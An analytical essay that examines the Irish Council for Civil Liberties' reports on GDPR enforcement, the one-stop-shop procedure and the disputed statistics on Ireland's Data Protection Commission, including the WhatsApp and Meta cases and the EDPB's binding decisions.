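# The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' reports on GDPR enforcement and the Irish bottleneck

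## How does the GDPR's one-stop-shop work, and why does Ireland matter so much?

The *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, is the EU's main law on personal data. Since 25 May 2018, it has governed what companies and public bodies may do with information about people. Each member state has its own independent regulator to enforce it, rather than a central EU agency. These regulators can investigate, order changes and impose fines. Ireland's is the Data Protection Commission (DPC). The heads of the regulators sit on the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), an EU body that issues guidance and settles disputes among its members.

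The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) is a membership organisation that has campaigned on rights in Ireland for more than 40 years, on issues from divorce and contraception to policing. It also persistently criticises the DPC. *Europe's enforcement paralysis* (Ryan and Toner, 2021), an ICCL report, called Ireland the GDPR's "worst bottleneck". Ryan and Toner thank two funders, Reset and Luminate, for supporting ICCL's work on data and digital rights.

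The reports' argument depends on the one-stop-shop, the rule that a firm active in several EU countries answers mainly to the regulator of the country where it has its main EU establishment. That regulator is the lead authority. Any other regulator is a concerned authority if the case affects its residents or territory.

The one-stop-shop benefits both firms and the people who complain about them. A firm with users in every member state deals with one regulator, its "sole interlocutor" in the words of Article 56 of the GDPR, and receives one decision that holds across the EU. Otherwise, it could face a separate investigation in each country and conflicting orders. People can complain to a nearby regulator in the local language, without following the firm abroad. The law firm Sidley, in *EU Commission Adopts New Rules for GDPR Enforcement* (2023), describes this as the "principle of proximity"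 behind the decentralised model.

### One complaint, step by step

Suppose a woman in Lisbon believes a messaging app misuses her data, and the company behind the app has its European headquarters in Dublin. She can complain to the Portuguese regulator. *The right to lodge a data protection complaint* (González Fuster, Ausloos and colleagues, 2022) explains that the GDPR lets people complain in the country where they live, the country where they work or the country of the alleged infringement. If the regulator does not handle her complaint, or tells her nothing about it for three months, she can sue the regulator in the Portuguese courts.

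The Portuguese regulator passes the case to the DPC through the Internal Market Information System (IMI), the database regulators use to exchange cross-border cases, and stays involved as a concerned authority. It may handle the case itself only if the case relates solely to an establishment in Portugal or substantially affects people only there. Even then, it must first tell the DPC, which has three weeks to decide whether to take over the case.

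The DPC then investigates. It may ask other regulators for information or run joint operations with them. Article 60 requires it to share relevant information with the concerned authorities and submit a draft decision to them "without delay", but sets no specific deadline.

Fixed deadlines begin only when the DPC circulates its draft decision. The concerned authorities then have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned" objection, which must show why the draft is wrong and what risk it poses to people's rights. If nobody objects, the draft binds all the authorities. If the DPC accepts an objection, it circulates a revised draft and the others have two weeks to respond. If it rejects one, it must refer the dispute to the EDPB.

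Under Article 65, the Board's members then vote on a binding decision (European Data Protection Board, 2020). They have one month to reach a two-thirds majority, or two if the case is complex. If they fail, they have two more weeks to decide by a simple majority, and the chair's vote breaks a tie. The decision covers only the points raised in the objections, and the lead authority must carry it out.

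The DPC must adopt a final decision addressed to the company within one month of the EDPB's notification. The Portuguese regulator informs the complainant. If her complaint is rejected, the Portuguese regulator issues the rejection itself, so that she can challenge it in a Portuguese court rather than an Irish one.

### The WhatsApp fine of 2021

The best-known early case to go through all the later stages concerned WhatsApp, which belongs to Facebook. The DPC opened it on 10 December 2018 to examine whether WhatsApp told people clearly enough what it did with their data, including non-users whose phone numbers were in users' contact lists. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Binding decision 1/2021* (2021), a common theme in several complaints and a request from the German federal regulator prompted the inquiry, but the DPC ran it on its own initiative and dealt with the individual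 complaints separately.

A DPC investigator finished a report in September 2019 and handed the file to a separate decision-maker. The DPC sent its draft decision to the concerned authorities on 24 December 2020, two years and two weeks after the inquiry began. Eight objected: Germany's federal regulator, Baden-Württemberg's state regulator, and the regulators of France, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Portugal. The DPC offered compromises, but none suited everyone, so it referred the dispute to the EDPB on 3 June 2021.

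Much of the argument was about the fine, which the DPC proposed to set between €30 million and €50 million. The DPC had found infringements of three articles of the GDPR and calculated a fine for each, but it planned to impose only the fine for the gravest, the failure to inform non-users. It cited Article 83(3), under which the total for linked infringements may not exceed "the amount specified for the gravest infringement". The German, French and Portuguese regulators objected that on this reading a company would pay the same for one infringement as for several. The EDPB agreed with them. It held that the "amount specified" is the legal maximum for that type of infringement, so the clause only caps the total, and the DPC had to count the other infringements as well. The German federal regulator also called the proposed sum "hardly noticeable for the undertaking". Poland objected that the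 fine was too low as well, but the EDPB set its objection aside because Poland had not explained the risk to people's rights.

The EDPB adopted its decision on 28 July 2021. It did not name a new figure but told the DPC to reassess the fine and increase it. On 2 September the Data Protection Commission (2021) announced the result: €225 million, with a reprimand and an order to bring the processing into line with the law. That is four and a half times the top of the range it had first proposed. (ICCL's 2023 report tried to count how often other regulators had overruled Irish drafts.)

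The WhatsApp case took 997 days from the opening of the inquiry to the announcement, and about three quarters of that time had passed before the other regulators saw a draft. The EDPB needed 44 days once it had a complete file. WhatsApp is still challenging the EDPB's ruling in court. The EU's General Court dismissed its action for annulment as inadmissible in December 2022. In its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union reversed that dismissal in February 2026 and sent the case back for a ruling on the merits.

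Another WhatsApp case started with a single complaint, which a German user made on the day the GDPR began to apply. The EDPB settled the regulators' dispute over the case in December 2022. The Data Protection Commission (2023) closed the case the next month with a fine of €5.5 million, more than four and a half years after the complaint.

### Why so many large cases go to Dublin

Ireland matters because many large technology companies chose to put their European headquarters there. Ryan and Toner list the DPC as lead authority for Apple, Google (with YouTube), Facebook (with Instagram and WhatsApp), Microsoft (with LinkedIn), TikTok, Twitter, and others including Adobe, Dropbox, eBay, Oracle, Salesforce, Shopify and Slack. Luxembourg leads on Amazon and PayPal, the Netherlands on Netflix and Uber, and Sweden on Spotify.

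Using freedom of information requests for IMI data, Ryan and Toner also found that 21% of all complaints that regulators referred to one another between May 2018 and May 2021 went to the DPC, more than to any other country's regulator. Ireland and six other countries (Spain, Germany, the Netherlands, France, Sweden and Luxembourg) together received 72%.

Ireland matters more because of the reach of the firms it regulates than because of the number of complaints it handles. Its share of a fifth is less than one might expect from the talk of a bottleneck, and by that measure alone it looks like one busy regulator among seven. But a simple count gives a complaint about one customer's deleted account the same weight as a complaint about a social network's advertising system. In the WhatsApp dispute, the German federal regulator put the number of people affected at 326 million users and 125 million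 non-users.

### Can nobody else act?

ICCL criticises the structure of enforcement as well as its speed. Ryan and Toner write that "no other GDPR enforcer in the EU can intervene" if the DPC asserts its lead role over a big technology firm with headquarters in Ireland. Until the DPC sends a draft decision, the other regulators have nothing to object to and the EDPB has no dispute to settle. ICCL therefore based its headline figure for 2021, that 98% of major cases referred to Ireland were unresolved, essentially on how many lacked a draft decision.

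The sentence is too strong, because the GDPR does contain exceptions. The main one is Article 66, which lets a concerned authority skip the normal procedure in exceptional circumstances and immediately impose provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months. It can then ask the EDPB for final measures. Any regulator can also go to the EDPB if the competent authority has failed to take appropriate action in an urgent situation, and the EDPB must then answer within two weeks, by simple majority. Under Article 61, a regulator that asks another for assistance and hears nothing for a month may take a provisional measure on its own territory without having to prove urgency.

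Hamburg's regulator tried this route in May 2021, when it issued a temporary order against Facebook over the use of WhatsApp data without waiting for a draft from the DPC. The order applied only in Germany. Hamburg then asked the EDPB to make the measures final. All Global News reported in *Ireland must swiftly investigate legality of Facebook WhatsApp data sharing says EDPB* that this led to the first urgent binding decision under the GDPR. The EDPB rejected Hamburg's request, finding that the conditions for showing an infringement and urgency were not met, and left it to Ireland to investigate swiftly.

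ICCL's *Economic & Reputational Risk of the DPC's Failure to Uphold EU Data Rights* (2021), which Ryan wrote that spring as a submission to an Irish parliamentary committee, also claims that no other enforcer can intervene. But it also reports that Hamburg had bypassed the DPC to act against Google in 2019 and that Italy had done so to act against TikTok. Ryan expected more such interventions because of a Belgian lawsuit then before the EU's highest court.

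The Belgian regulator had sued Facebook in Brussels in 2015 over cookies, "Like" buttons and other tools that recorded the browsing of people in Belgium, whether or not they had a Facebook account. It won in February 2018. Facebook appealed, the GDPR began to apply, and the appeal court asked whether a regulator that was not the lead authority could still pursue the company for what it did from then on. In January 2021 an adviser to the Court of Justice, Advocate General Bobek, gave an opinion that ICCL took as permission to bypass Ireland. (ICCL's submission attributes the opinion to the Court itself, which had not yet ruled.)

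In June 2021, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in its *Judgment in Case C-645/19 Facebook Ireland and Others* (2021) that the lead authority is competent as a general rule and other regulators only by exception. For conduct under the GDPR, another regulator may take a company to court only in local cases under Article 56(2) or urgent ones under Article 66, and only if it respects the cooperation procedures. The Court also warned that the lead authority may not ignore other regulators, whose objections block a draft decision at least temporarily. This gives them a real check on bad decisions but does little when the lead authority has not made a decision.

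ICCL's claim therefore largely holds, except in local and urgent cases. Otherwise, if the DPC is a firm's lead regulator, no other regulator can obtain a decision against that firm until the DPC produces a draft.

### The regulator or the rules?

In 2021, ICCL's first proposed remedy was to reform the DPC by adding two commissioners and holding an independent review. González Fuster and colleagues, thirteen legal scholars commissioned by the digital rights group Access Now, put more of the blame on the law. They point out that the GDPR does not define a complaint or what it means to "handle" one. It mentions amicable settlements only in a recital, for a narrow set of cases, yet regulators have come to rely on them. The scholars examined regulators' websites in eleven countries and found that cross-border complaints were much harder to lodge than domestic ones, and that complainants learned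 little about what would happen next. This weakens the proximity argument for the one-stop-shop, since a local contact is of limited use if it cannot explain the procedure.

Ireland was not among the eleven countries, so these faults at least are not unique to the DPC. But the study covers access to complaints. It does not measure how long lead authorities take to produce drafts, and it cannot show that the rules, rather than the DPC, caused the Irish delays.

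Sidley's account of the European Commission's 2023 reform proposal offers a better explanation. Each country applies its own procedural law to GDPR cases, so a company's right to be heard or to see the file varies by country, which hinders cooperation. The European Data Protection Board's record of the WhatsApp dispute shows, for example, that the DPC took three rounds of submissions from WhatsApp before it circulated a draft. When the German federal regulator wanted a fine large enough to dent the group's profits, the DPC answered that this idea came from German law. The DPC also declined to give more weight to an earlier Dutch investigation, partly because that would add "an unnecessary element of risk" if WhatsApp challenged the decision in the Irish courts. A lead authority decides for the whole EU but must defend its decision before its own national judges, which gives it a reason to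 be slow and careful that the objecting regulators do not share. EU legislators have since accepted part of this diagnosis in *Regulation (EU) 2025/2518* (2025), which adds common procedural rules from April 2027.

Ryan and Toner answer the design argument by pointing to Spain, whose regulator sent out far more draft decisions under the same GDPR and with a smaller budget. The comparison is awkward for the DPC but not conclusive, because Spain has its own procedural law and does not lead on Google or Facebook, so its cases may have been easier to finish. The GDPR's design does explain why Irish delays, whatever their cause, held up everyone else. The GDPR sets time limits for objections, the EDPB's vote and the final decision, but none for the investigation that has to come first.

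## Were 98% of Ireland's major cases really unresolved in 2021?

On 13 September 2021, eleven days after the WhatsApp fine, ICCL claimed that 98% of major cases referred to Ireland "remain unresolved". The DPC called the figures inaccurate, and the Irish government later rejected the claim in parliament. ICCL based the claim on a count of four draft decisions in three years, which has proved accurate. But the 98% figure was wrong, at least as ICCL worded it, because not every file it counted was major and a file could be resolved without a draft decision.

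### How ICCL reached the figure

Ryan and Toner used freedom of information requests to obtain the number of draft decisions that each lead authority had recorded in IMI between May 2018 and May 2021. They took the number of cases each authority led from the European Data Protection Board's *Overview on resources made available by Member States to the Data Protection* (2021), compiled for the European Parliament's civil liberties committee. Ireland led 164 cases and had sent out 4 draft decisions, which left 160 cases (97.6%) without one.

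The same sum gives very different results for other large lead authorities. (The draft counts for Luxembourg, Sweden, France and Germany come from subtracting Ryan and Toner's backlogs from the EDPB's case counts.)

| Lead authority | Cases led | Draft decisions | Share with a draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 164 | 4 | 2% |
| Luxembourg | 91 | 8 | 9% |
| Sweden | 111 | 22 | 20% |
| France | 127 | 32 | 25% |
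| Germany | 183 | 78 | 43% |
| Spain | 79 | 41 | 52% |

Luxembourg, whose regulator leads cases against Amazon and PayPal, has the second-lowest share. Cases against very large firms may take longer everywhere, but Ireland's share is still by far the lowest.

The EDPB attached warnings to its case counts. An entry in the IMI case register may represent one complaint or several. It may also record something that will never lead to a draft decision, such as a request for another regulator's assistance or the transfer of a complaint that turns out not to involve cross-border processing. The register also omits cases in which regulators are still deciding who should lead, so the true number of cross-border cases was probably higher. ICCL's 164 is therefore a count of register entries, and nobody outside the regulators could tell how many were awaiting a draft decision.

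The register also does not distinguish major cases from minor ones. "Cross-border" is a legal category that includes small matters. The Data Protection Commission (DPC) describes one complaint in which a man in Malta had asked Airbnb for a copy of his data and received a link that did not work. The DPC treated this as cross-border because Airbnb applies the same policies across the EU.

ICCL had used a different total in its April 2021 submission to the Irish parliament's justice committee, which said that the DPC had delivered four decisions in 196 cases. It took both numbers from a letter that Ulrich Kelber, Germany's federal data protection commissioner, had sent to the European Parliament on 16 March. Kelber's count ran to the end of 2020, and the EDPB's to the end of May 2021. The EDPB's total was 32 lower even though regulators were still opening cases, so the two totals probably did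 not cover quite the same things. Kelber also wrote of four final decisions, whereas Ryan and Toner counted four drafts. The choice of total hardly affects the headline, since 192 out of 196 is also 98%.

### Spain, and the rest of the 2021 report

Ryan and Toner's best evidence against the DPC is the comparison with Spain, whose regulator produced 41 drafts on a 2021 budget of €15.8 million, while the DPC produced 4 on €19.1 million. Budgets are a crude guide because both regulators also do a lot of domestic work, but the EDPB's staffing figures show a sharper contrast. At the start of 2021, Ireland had 148 people working on complaints, enforcement and sanctions, and put 46% of that effort into cross-border cases, the equivalent of roughly 68 people. Spain had 74 people and put in 12%, the equivalent of roughly 9. The EDPB cautions that regulators understood the question about the split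 differently, so these numbers are rough. Still, a shortage of staff does not convincingly explain why the DPC produced about a tenth as many drafts as Spain's regulator. The difficulty of the Irish cases could explain part of the gap.

The report also covered enforcement across the EU. Of 197 final cross-border decisions up to July 2021, 44% included a corrective measure such as a fine, a reprimand or an order. In another 43%, the regulator dismissed the complaint or found no infringement. Ryan and Toner present the 44% as a sign of weak enforcement, but that figure alone is not enough to establish this, because regulators should dismiss complaints without merit. Their breakdown by subject is more informative. The right to have one's data erased came up most often, which suggests regulators were mostly resolving disputes about individuals' requests.

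The report's other prominent figure is the share of regulators' staff who were technology specialists, 9.7%. Ryan and Toner collected staff numbers from 26 national and 15 German state regulators and found 293 specialists among 3,014 people. They included people in policy, research and certification who focus on technology, but not office IT staff. Fifteen member states had four specialists or fewer. Graham Doyle, a deputy commissioner at the DPC, replied that no regulator would have every technical skill in-house. The DPC had just arranged to use five outside companies under a framework worth more than €2 million.

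Ryan and Toner made three recommendations. They called for reform of the DPC, which they said must move from "emphasising guidance to emphasising enforcement". They wanted the European Commission to take legal action for breaches of EU law, known as infringement proceedings, against member states that put data protection at risk. They also wanted the Commission to ask regulators for quarterly figures on how many days each case took, which investigative and sanctioning powers they used, and how many cases they led. These figures were to include "the number of separate cases or complaints combined" in each case, which ICCL would have needed to defend its 98% figure.

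### Cases and complaints

In the DPC's first reply, published in IT Pro's *Irish data regulator fails to resolve 98% of big tech GDPR cases*, Doyle said the DPC had received more than 1,200 cross-border complaints from other regulators since May 2018 and had resolved over 600 of them. His description was loose, because the DPC's March 2022 statistics show that it had received 1,150 valid cross-border complaints by the end of 2021, and that regulators abroad had referred only 588 of those to it as lead authority. Doyle may have been counting complaints before the DPC had checked whether they were valid.

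The March 2022 statistics set out the DPC's case more fully. The DPC was the lead authority for 969 of the complaints and had concluded 634 of them, or 65%. Of these, 544 ended in amicable resolution, a settlement between the complainant and the company, and 82 ended because the complainant stopped pursuing the matter. The remaining eight ended in other ways.

ICCL divided draft decisions by register entries and got 2%, while the DPC divided concluded complaints by all complaints and got 65%. The dates differ by seven months, but the difference in units matters far more. The WhatsApp inquiry counted as one draft decision in ICCL's figure. It added no concluded complaints to the DPC's figure at first, because the 30 complaints linked to it were still open at the end of 2021, four months after the €225 million fine. In another case, a parent complained that Google had left a child's embarrassing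 videos on YouTube, and Google removed the account after the DPC intervened. The DPC's statistics count that as a concluded complaint, but it added nothing to the number of draft decisions.

The DPC's figures also allow a comparison with other countries using its preferred unit, the complaint. It had passed 77 complaints to lead authorities elsewhere in the EU and the wider European Economic Area, and they had concluded 29 of them, or 38%. By that standard the DPC was faster. But nine of those 29 complaints ended in a decision under Article 60, the procedure for draft decisions, compared with at most eight of the 634 the DPC had concluded. The foreign sample is small, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the DPC made formal decisions unusually rarely.

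ICCL answered these points after the justice committee of the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, met five members of the European Parliament on 22 September 2022 (Oireachtas, 2022). Someone at the meeting had objected that the committee's figures confused cases with complaints. ICCL's director, Liam Herrick, defended counting cases in a letter of 26 September, *Application of the GDPR and meeting with LIBE Committee* (2022). He pointed out that a regulator may open a case without a complaint and that IMI was the only live source that covered every country.

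Herrick conceded that IMI data "come with caveats". The count could be too low if some cases did not yet have an identified lead authority, or too high if the register included inactive cases or cases that another authority led. IMI did not show whether either had happened. But he denied that settled complaints inflated the Irish backlog. He argued that the 544 amicable resolutions were "evidently" not in it, because the backlog in IMI was only about half the number of complaints that the DPC itself listed as open.

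That conclusion does not follow, because one case can contain several complaints, as Herrick's own letter explains. The 160 entries could have included all 335 of the DPC's open complaints and hundreds of settled ones. The DPC's account does not settle the question either. It says regulators mark individual complaints as closed in IMI, but that the EDPB's published statistics omit those closures.

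ICCL's wording is inaccurate on either account. If settled complaints stayed in the register, some of the 160 "unresolved" cases were finished. If they dropped out, ICCL's percentage leaves out most of the work the DPC had completed and cannot describe all the cases "referred to Ireland".

The DPC's formal inquiries, which it opens where it sees a potentially significant risk to people in the EU, are a better test of the major cases. The law firm Covington reported that the DPC had opened 35 cross-border inquiries since May 2018 and that 31 were still running at the end of 2021. The DPC had circulated nine draft decisions. So 89% of the major investigations were unfinished, and about three quarters had not reached a draft. That is lower than 98%, but it supports much of ICCL's complaint without depending on the IMI register.

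### Amicable resolution

The argument about numbers led to one about whether the DPC should settle so many complaints. Section 109 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018 lets the DPC "take such steps as it considers appropriate" to help the parties settle if it sees a reasonable likelihood that they will agree within a reasonable time. Once they agree, the law treats the complaint as withdrawn. If they cannot agree, a cross-border complaint goes to a draft decision.

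Helen Dixon, the Data Protection Commissioner, told the justice committee in April 2021 that the DPC was "obliged to seek to resolve [a complaint] amicably" and then to produce an outcome that might not be a decision. Ryan (2021), in *Responding to Data Protection Commissioner's remarks at the Justice Committee Hearing*, replied that the GDPR requires a regulator to investigate every complaint to an appropriate extent and tell the complainant the outcome. ICCL's 2022 letter added that section 109 leaves the DPC free not to seek a settlement, and that section 113 requires a draft decision on every cross-border complaint that nobody has withdrawn. The text favours ICCL on the first point, since the DPC's own guide to the law describes an obligation to *consider* whether a settlement is likely, which is weaker than an obligation to seek one.

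Settlements have advantages for complainants. In March 2020, the DPC received a complaint from an Austrian man who had lost access to his Instagram account and could not get it deleted, because the deletion tool was inside the account. The DPC persuaded Facebook to help him prove the account was his. He was then able to erase it, and told the DPC he was satisfied. A formal decision might have taken years, and complainants who want one can refuse to settle. But the settlement included no finding on whether a deletion tool inside the account was good enough for other people who had been locked out.

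This is the core of ICCL's objection, and it carries more weight because so many complaints concern the same companies. Ten firms accounted for 86% of the cross-border complaints that the DPC led up to the end of 2021. Facebook's parent, Meta, accounted for 30% and its subsidiary WhatsApp for another 9%. ICCL wrote that "most or all" of the 544 settlements involved these ten "repeat offender companies". "Most" is correct, because only about 136 complaints concerned other companies, so at least 400 of the settlements must have involved the ten. "Repeat offender" is harder to support, since a complaint does not prove an infringement and a settlement leaves open whether there was one, which ICCL would say is the problem with settling.

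ICCL also cited the EDPB's Guidelines 06/2022 on amicable settlements, which it says advise against settlement where there is a "likelihood of further violations in the future". It accused the DPC of settling 86% of concluded complaints "despite this". This criticism is unfair to the DPC because nearly all of the 544 settlements must have come before the guidelines. The settlements had all taken place by the end of 2021, while the DPC says the guidelines were adopted in November 2021 and ICCL dates them to May 2022.

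The Data Protection Commission still settled most complaints after 2021. It reported concluding 975 complaints by April 2023, 83% of them by amicable resolution. Subtracting the earlier figures leaves 341 complaints concluded after 2021, of which roughly 265, or nearly four in five, were settled. The ten most complained-about firms by then accounted for 87% of the total.

The guidelines had a clearer effect on how the DPC recorded its settlements. They called for an Article 60 decision recording each settlement, which the DPC had not produced before. By April 2023 it had put 246 complaint-based cases through the Article 60 procedure, of which 233 recorded settlements and 13 were draft decisions of the older kind. There were also 8 draft decisions from large inquiries that the DPC had opened itself. A count of Article 60 cases in 2023 would therefore make the DPC look much more productive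 than in 2021, mostly because it had changed how it recorded settlements.

### The quarrel with the justice committee

The justice committee took up ICCL's figures before the September 2021 report came out. It heard Dixon, Ryan, the privacy campaigner Max Schrems and the solicitor Fred Logue in April 2021 and issued its recommendations on 22 July, according to the Oireachtas announcement *Report on the topic of 'GDPR' published by Justice Committee* (2021). The Irish Times' *Civil rights 'in peril' unless data protection watchdog is reformed, says committee* reports 196 cases up to December 2020 and draft decisions in four. Herrick later wrote that the committee's figures "appear to come from our report of 2021", but that report came out two months after the committee's. The figures match those in Kelber's letter, which ICCL had cited in its submission. Herrick also called the 196 a backlog,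 though it was the total number of cases.

When the Dáil, the lower house, debated the committee's report on 6 October 2022, even its supporters had doubts about the numbers (Oireachtas, *Report of the Joint Committee on Justice on GDPR*, 2022). The committee's chair, James Lawless, contrasted Ireland's four decisions with 852 in Austria and 700 in Spain, but allowed that the statistics might be "somewhat skewed" by the way the DPC closed cases. The figures were not comparable, because Spain had produced only 41 cross-border drafts up to May 2021 and its 700 must have included other kinds of decision. Another deputy said that the visiting members of the European Parliament had put the share of cases with decisions at 65%, compared with the committee's 2%. He noted that the DPC had not contacted the committee to correct anything, and took this to mean that it was content with the report.

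Anne Rabbitte, a junior minister speaking for the government, said the 98% claim was incorrect and that the DPC had concluded 73% of the cross-border complaints it led. She was answering a claim about cases with a figure about complaints, as the DPC had done. Patrick Costello, a committee member, "utterly" rejected her view that the DPC had been very effective. He wanted an independent review to examine the DPC's use of amicable resolution and what it meant by "resolved" and "concluded".

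The DPC objected almost 18 months after the committee's report, in a nine-page letter that Doyle sent Lawless on 30 December 2022, according to the Irish Examiner's *Data protection watchdog in dispute with Dáil committee over 'inaccurate data'*. Doyle wanted to correct "a number of inaccuracies" and complained that the DPC had not seen the report in advance. He wrote that there was "little to no basis in fact" for the committee's concerns about slow cases and citizens' rights, and that by most important measures the DPC was Europe's best-performing data protection authority.

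The committee replied in January 2023 that it was "satisfied" with how it had produced the report and did not normally show drafts to interested parties. It suggested that the DPC could present its side in person. Ryan used the dispute to repeat ICCL's call for an independent review. The government had agreed in July 2022 to recruit the two extra commissioners that ICCL wanted, but it had asked the DPC to carry out the review itself.

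## Were most Irish decisions overruled by other regulators, and what has happened since?

The EDPB overruled the DPC in most of its big social media cases, but probably not in most of its cases overall. In May 2023 ICCL shifted its focus from how few draft decisions the DPC produced to what happened to them. Ryan (2023) claimed in *5 years* that the EDPB had overruled 75% of Ireland's decisions in cross-border investigations. ICCL lowered the figure to 67% sixteen days later, and a fuller list of decisions lowers it to 60% at most.

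### Rebuilding the 75%

Ryan worked from two public EDPB lists. The first, a register of final one-stop-shop decisions, held five Irish decisions up to the end of November 2022, excluding amicable resolutions. He added three that the DPC announced in January 2023, for a total of eight. The second is a list of binding decisions, six of which concerned Irish drafts, equal to 75% of the eight. Apart from Ireland, the EDPB had overruled only France, and only once. Ryan counted 54 French decisions.

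Ryan did not name the eight Irish decisions. The DPC's announcements and the EDPB's records, including its *Consistency* page, show at least ten for the same period.

| Final decision | Company and subject | EDPB binding decision |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | Ryanair, access to personal data | None |
| December 2020 | Twitter, reporting of a data breach | November 2020 |
| December 2020 | Groupon, a user's complaint | None |
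| September 2021 | WhatsApp, transparency | July 2021 |
| March 2022 | Facebook, data breaches in 2018 | None |
| September 2022 | Instagram, children's data | July 2022 |
| November 2022 | Facebook, scraping of users' data | None |
| January 2023 | Facebook, legal basis for advertising | December 2022 |
| January 2023 | Instagram, legal basis for advertising | December 2022 |
| January 2023 | WhatsApp, legal basis for service improvement and security | December 2022 |

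The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2020* (2021) covers the first three. Groupon came close to an EDPB ruling, but the Data Protection Commission's *Case Studies Cross-border Complaints* explains that the other regulators withdrew their objections in time. The two Facebook cases without a ruling ended in sizeable fines, €265 million for the scraping case, according to EFDPO's *Irish Supervisory Authority announces decision in Facebook "Data Scraping" inquiry* (2022), and €17 million for the data breach case, according to Digital Watch's *Meta fined €17m by Irish DPA*. Facebook runs one service across the EU, so the breach case was almost certainly cross-border too.

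ICCL's count of eight decisions left out the Instagram decision of September 2022, which carried a €405 million fine, and one other. After publishing the report, Ryan asked the EDPB in *Query about Registry entry* why the Instagram decision was missing from the register. The EDPB replied that the register was voluntary, that it published entries only with the national regulators' approval, and that some decisions were waiting for a summary. It promised to add the decision soon. ICCL then recalculated the rate as six out of nine, or 67%, in the corrected web version of the report, *5 years* (2023). ICCL deserves some credit for raising an omission whose correction weakened its own headline. But its updated press release, *EU Big Tech enforcement reaches crisis point ahead of 5-year anniversary* (2023), still puts the number of Irish decisions at eight, which cannot give a rate of 67%.

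The original 75% was wrong even on the data Ryan had. He counted the EDPB's ruling on Instagram among the six overruled decisions but left the final decision that followed it out of the total of eight. Without Instagram, the rate would have been five out of eight, or 63%.

Ryan also wrote that the rate would rise to 88% without the three decisions of January 2023, and that he had included them to give the DPC "the benefit of all available information". But the EDPB had overruled the DPC in all three cases, so leaving them out must lower the rate, not raise it. The EDPB had overruled two of the remaining five decisions (Twitter and WhatsApp), or 40%. Keeping the unmatched Instagram ruling would make it 60%. The nearest match for 88% is seven out of eight, so Ryan may have left the three cases in both totals and miscounted the rulings, but he did not show the calculation. The mistake spread,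 for example to IET's *75 per cent of Irish data watchdog's GDPR decisions overruled*.

### How much depends on the denominator

With only ten decisions, each one moves the rate by several points, so reasonable choices about what to count can change it a lot. The three rulings of December 2022 came on the same day and concerned much the same legal question. Treating them as one dispute gives four out of eight, or 50%. But ICCL's argument was about large technology companies, and hardly anyone would count Ryanair or Groupon among them. Leaving those two out gives six out of eight, or 75% again.

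The DPC's statistics suggest a much lower rate for its work as a whole. By April 2023 it had sent other regulators 21 draft decisions, not counting records of settlements. The EDPB has ruled on eight Irish drafts in total: the six that ICCL counted, one on Meta's data transfers, published a week after ICCL's report, and one on TikTok later in 2023. So at most eight of the 21 drafts, or 38%, can have ended in a ruling. Many of the others probably concerned a single person's complaint, so foreign regulators had less reason to contest them.

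Ryan was right to exclude amicable resolutions, because other regulators have little to object to when the complainant and the company have already agreed. Including the 233 that the DPC had recorded by then would lower the rate to below 4%. But excluding them means the rate covers a small part of the DPC's work, and ICCL's statement to the press that the EDPB overruled most of the DPC's "decisions on investigative EU cases" is easy to misread as covering all of it.

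### Did the EDPB "overrule" the DPC?

Helen Dixon, the Data Protection Commissioner, rejected the report in an interview on RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, on 22 May 2023. According to ICCL's *Statement on remarks by Data Protection Commissioner on RTE Six One News* (2023), she did not accept that other regulators had "overruled" her office, and said of the 75% figure, "I'm not sure it is even a statistic".

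ICCL replied the next day by citing a case that had just ended. The DPC had announced a record €1.2 billion fine on Meta for transferring European users' data to the United States. The DPC's draft decision had proposed no fine. The EDPB found that this "does not comply with the GDPR" and made the DPC impose one. But the draft had already found the transfers unlawful and proposed to suspend them, so the EDPB added a penalty without reversing the DPC's main finding.

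Ryan's method counts any decision that went through a binding ruling as overruled. But guidelines from the EDPB (2023) describe the procedure as a way to resolve conflicting views on the merits of a case, and the Board can reject objections as well as accept them. It could in principle side with the DPC on every point, and the method would still count the decision as overruled. This did not inflate the Irish figure, because the EDPB demanded something tougher each time, but it does group very different rulings together.

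In its final decision in the Facebook case of January 2023, the Data Protection Commission (2023) wrote that the EDPB had "directed changes to certain of the positions" in its draft, while the Irish Times (2023) reported that the EDPB had ordered the DPC to throw out its original decision. The DPC's wording is literally accurate, because it had already proposed fines of up to €59 million on Facebook and Instagram for failing to be open with users, and the EDPB did not dispute that failure. But the EDPB rejected the DPC's view that Meta could rely on its contract with users as a legal basis for personalised advertising, which was the more important question for Meta's business.

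"Overruled" is a fair word for that. It fits the 2021 WhatsApp case less well, because the EDPB agreed with much of the DPC's draft and rejected some objections, though it told the DPC to increase the fine. Dixon was right that a single percentage hides these differences, but her case would have been stronger if she had said how many rulings changed the substance of a draft, and which ones.

The DPC's conduct is also hard to reconcile with her objection to the word. In its December 2022 rulings, the EDPB had told the DPC to change its drafts and carry out new investigations into Meta's services. The DPC asked the EU's General Court to annul the instructions to investigate. At a hearing in April 2024, its barrister, Brian Kennelly, argued that the power to order new investigations would plainly erode the one-stop-shop, according to LexisNexis' *Irish DPC challenges EDPB authority to order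 new Meta probes* (2024). If other authorities could make the lead authority redo every part of an investigation, its lead role would mean little. The General Court sided with the EDPB in 2025, according to Mondaq's *EU Court Affirms Authority of EDPB*.

The judgment matters because, without this power, a lead authority could keep an awkward question from the other regulators by leaving it out of its investigation, and they would have no findings on it to correct. But the EDPB can use the power only in a dispute over a draft decision, so it can't use it when an investigation never produces a draft.

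### Reprimands and budgets across Europe

Ryan also counted what regulators did when they found an infringement. The corrected figures up to late 2022 are 160 enforcement measures, 63% of them reprimands, with 50 compliance orders and 29 fines. These figures are inconsistent, because 63% of 160 is about 101 reprimands, and adding the orders and fines brings the total to 180.

The correction suggests why. Before ICCL added the Instagram decision, it had reported 159 measures, 49 orders and 28 fines. Adding the decision raised the total by only one, even though it included both an order and a fine. The 160 must therefore be the number of decisions that included at least one measure, and some included several. A company that received a reprimand may also have received a fine, so Ryan's phrase "merely reprimands" goes too far. Even so, the 50 orders and 29 fines can account for at most 79 of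 the 160 decisions. At least 81, or just over half, must have ended in only a reprimand.

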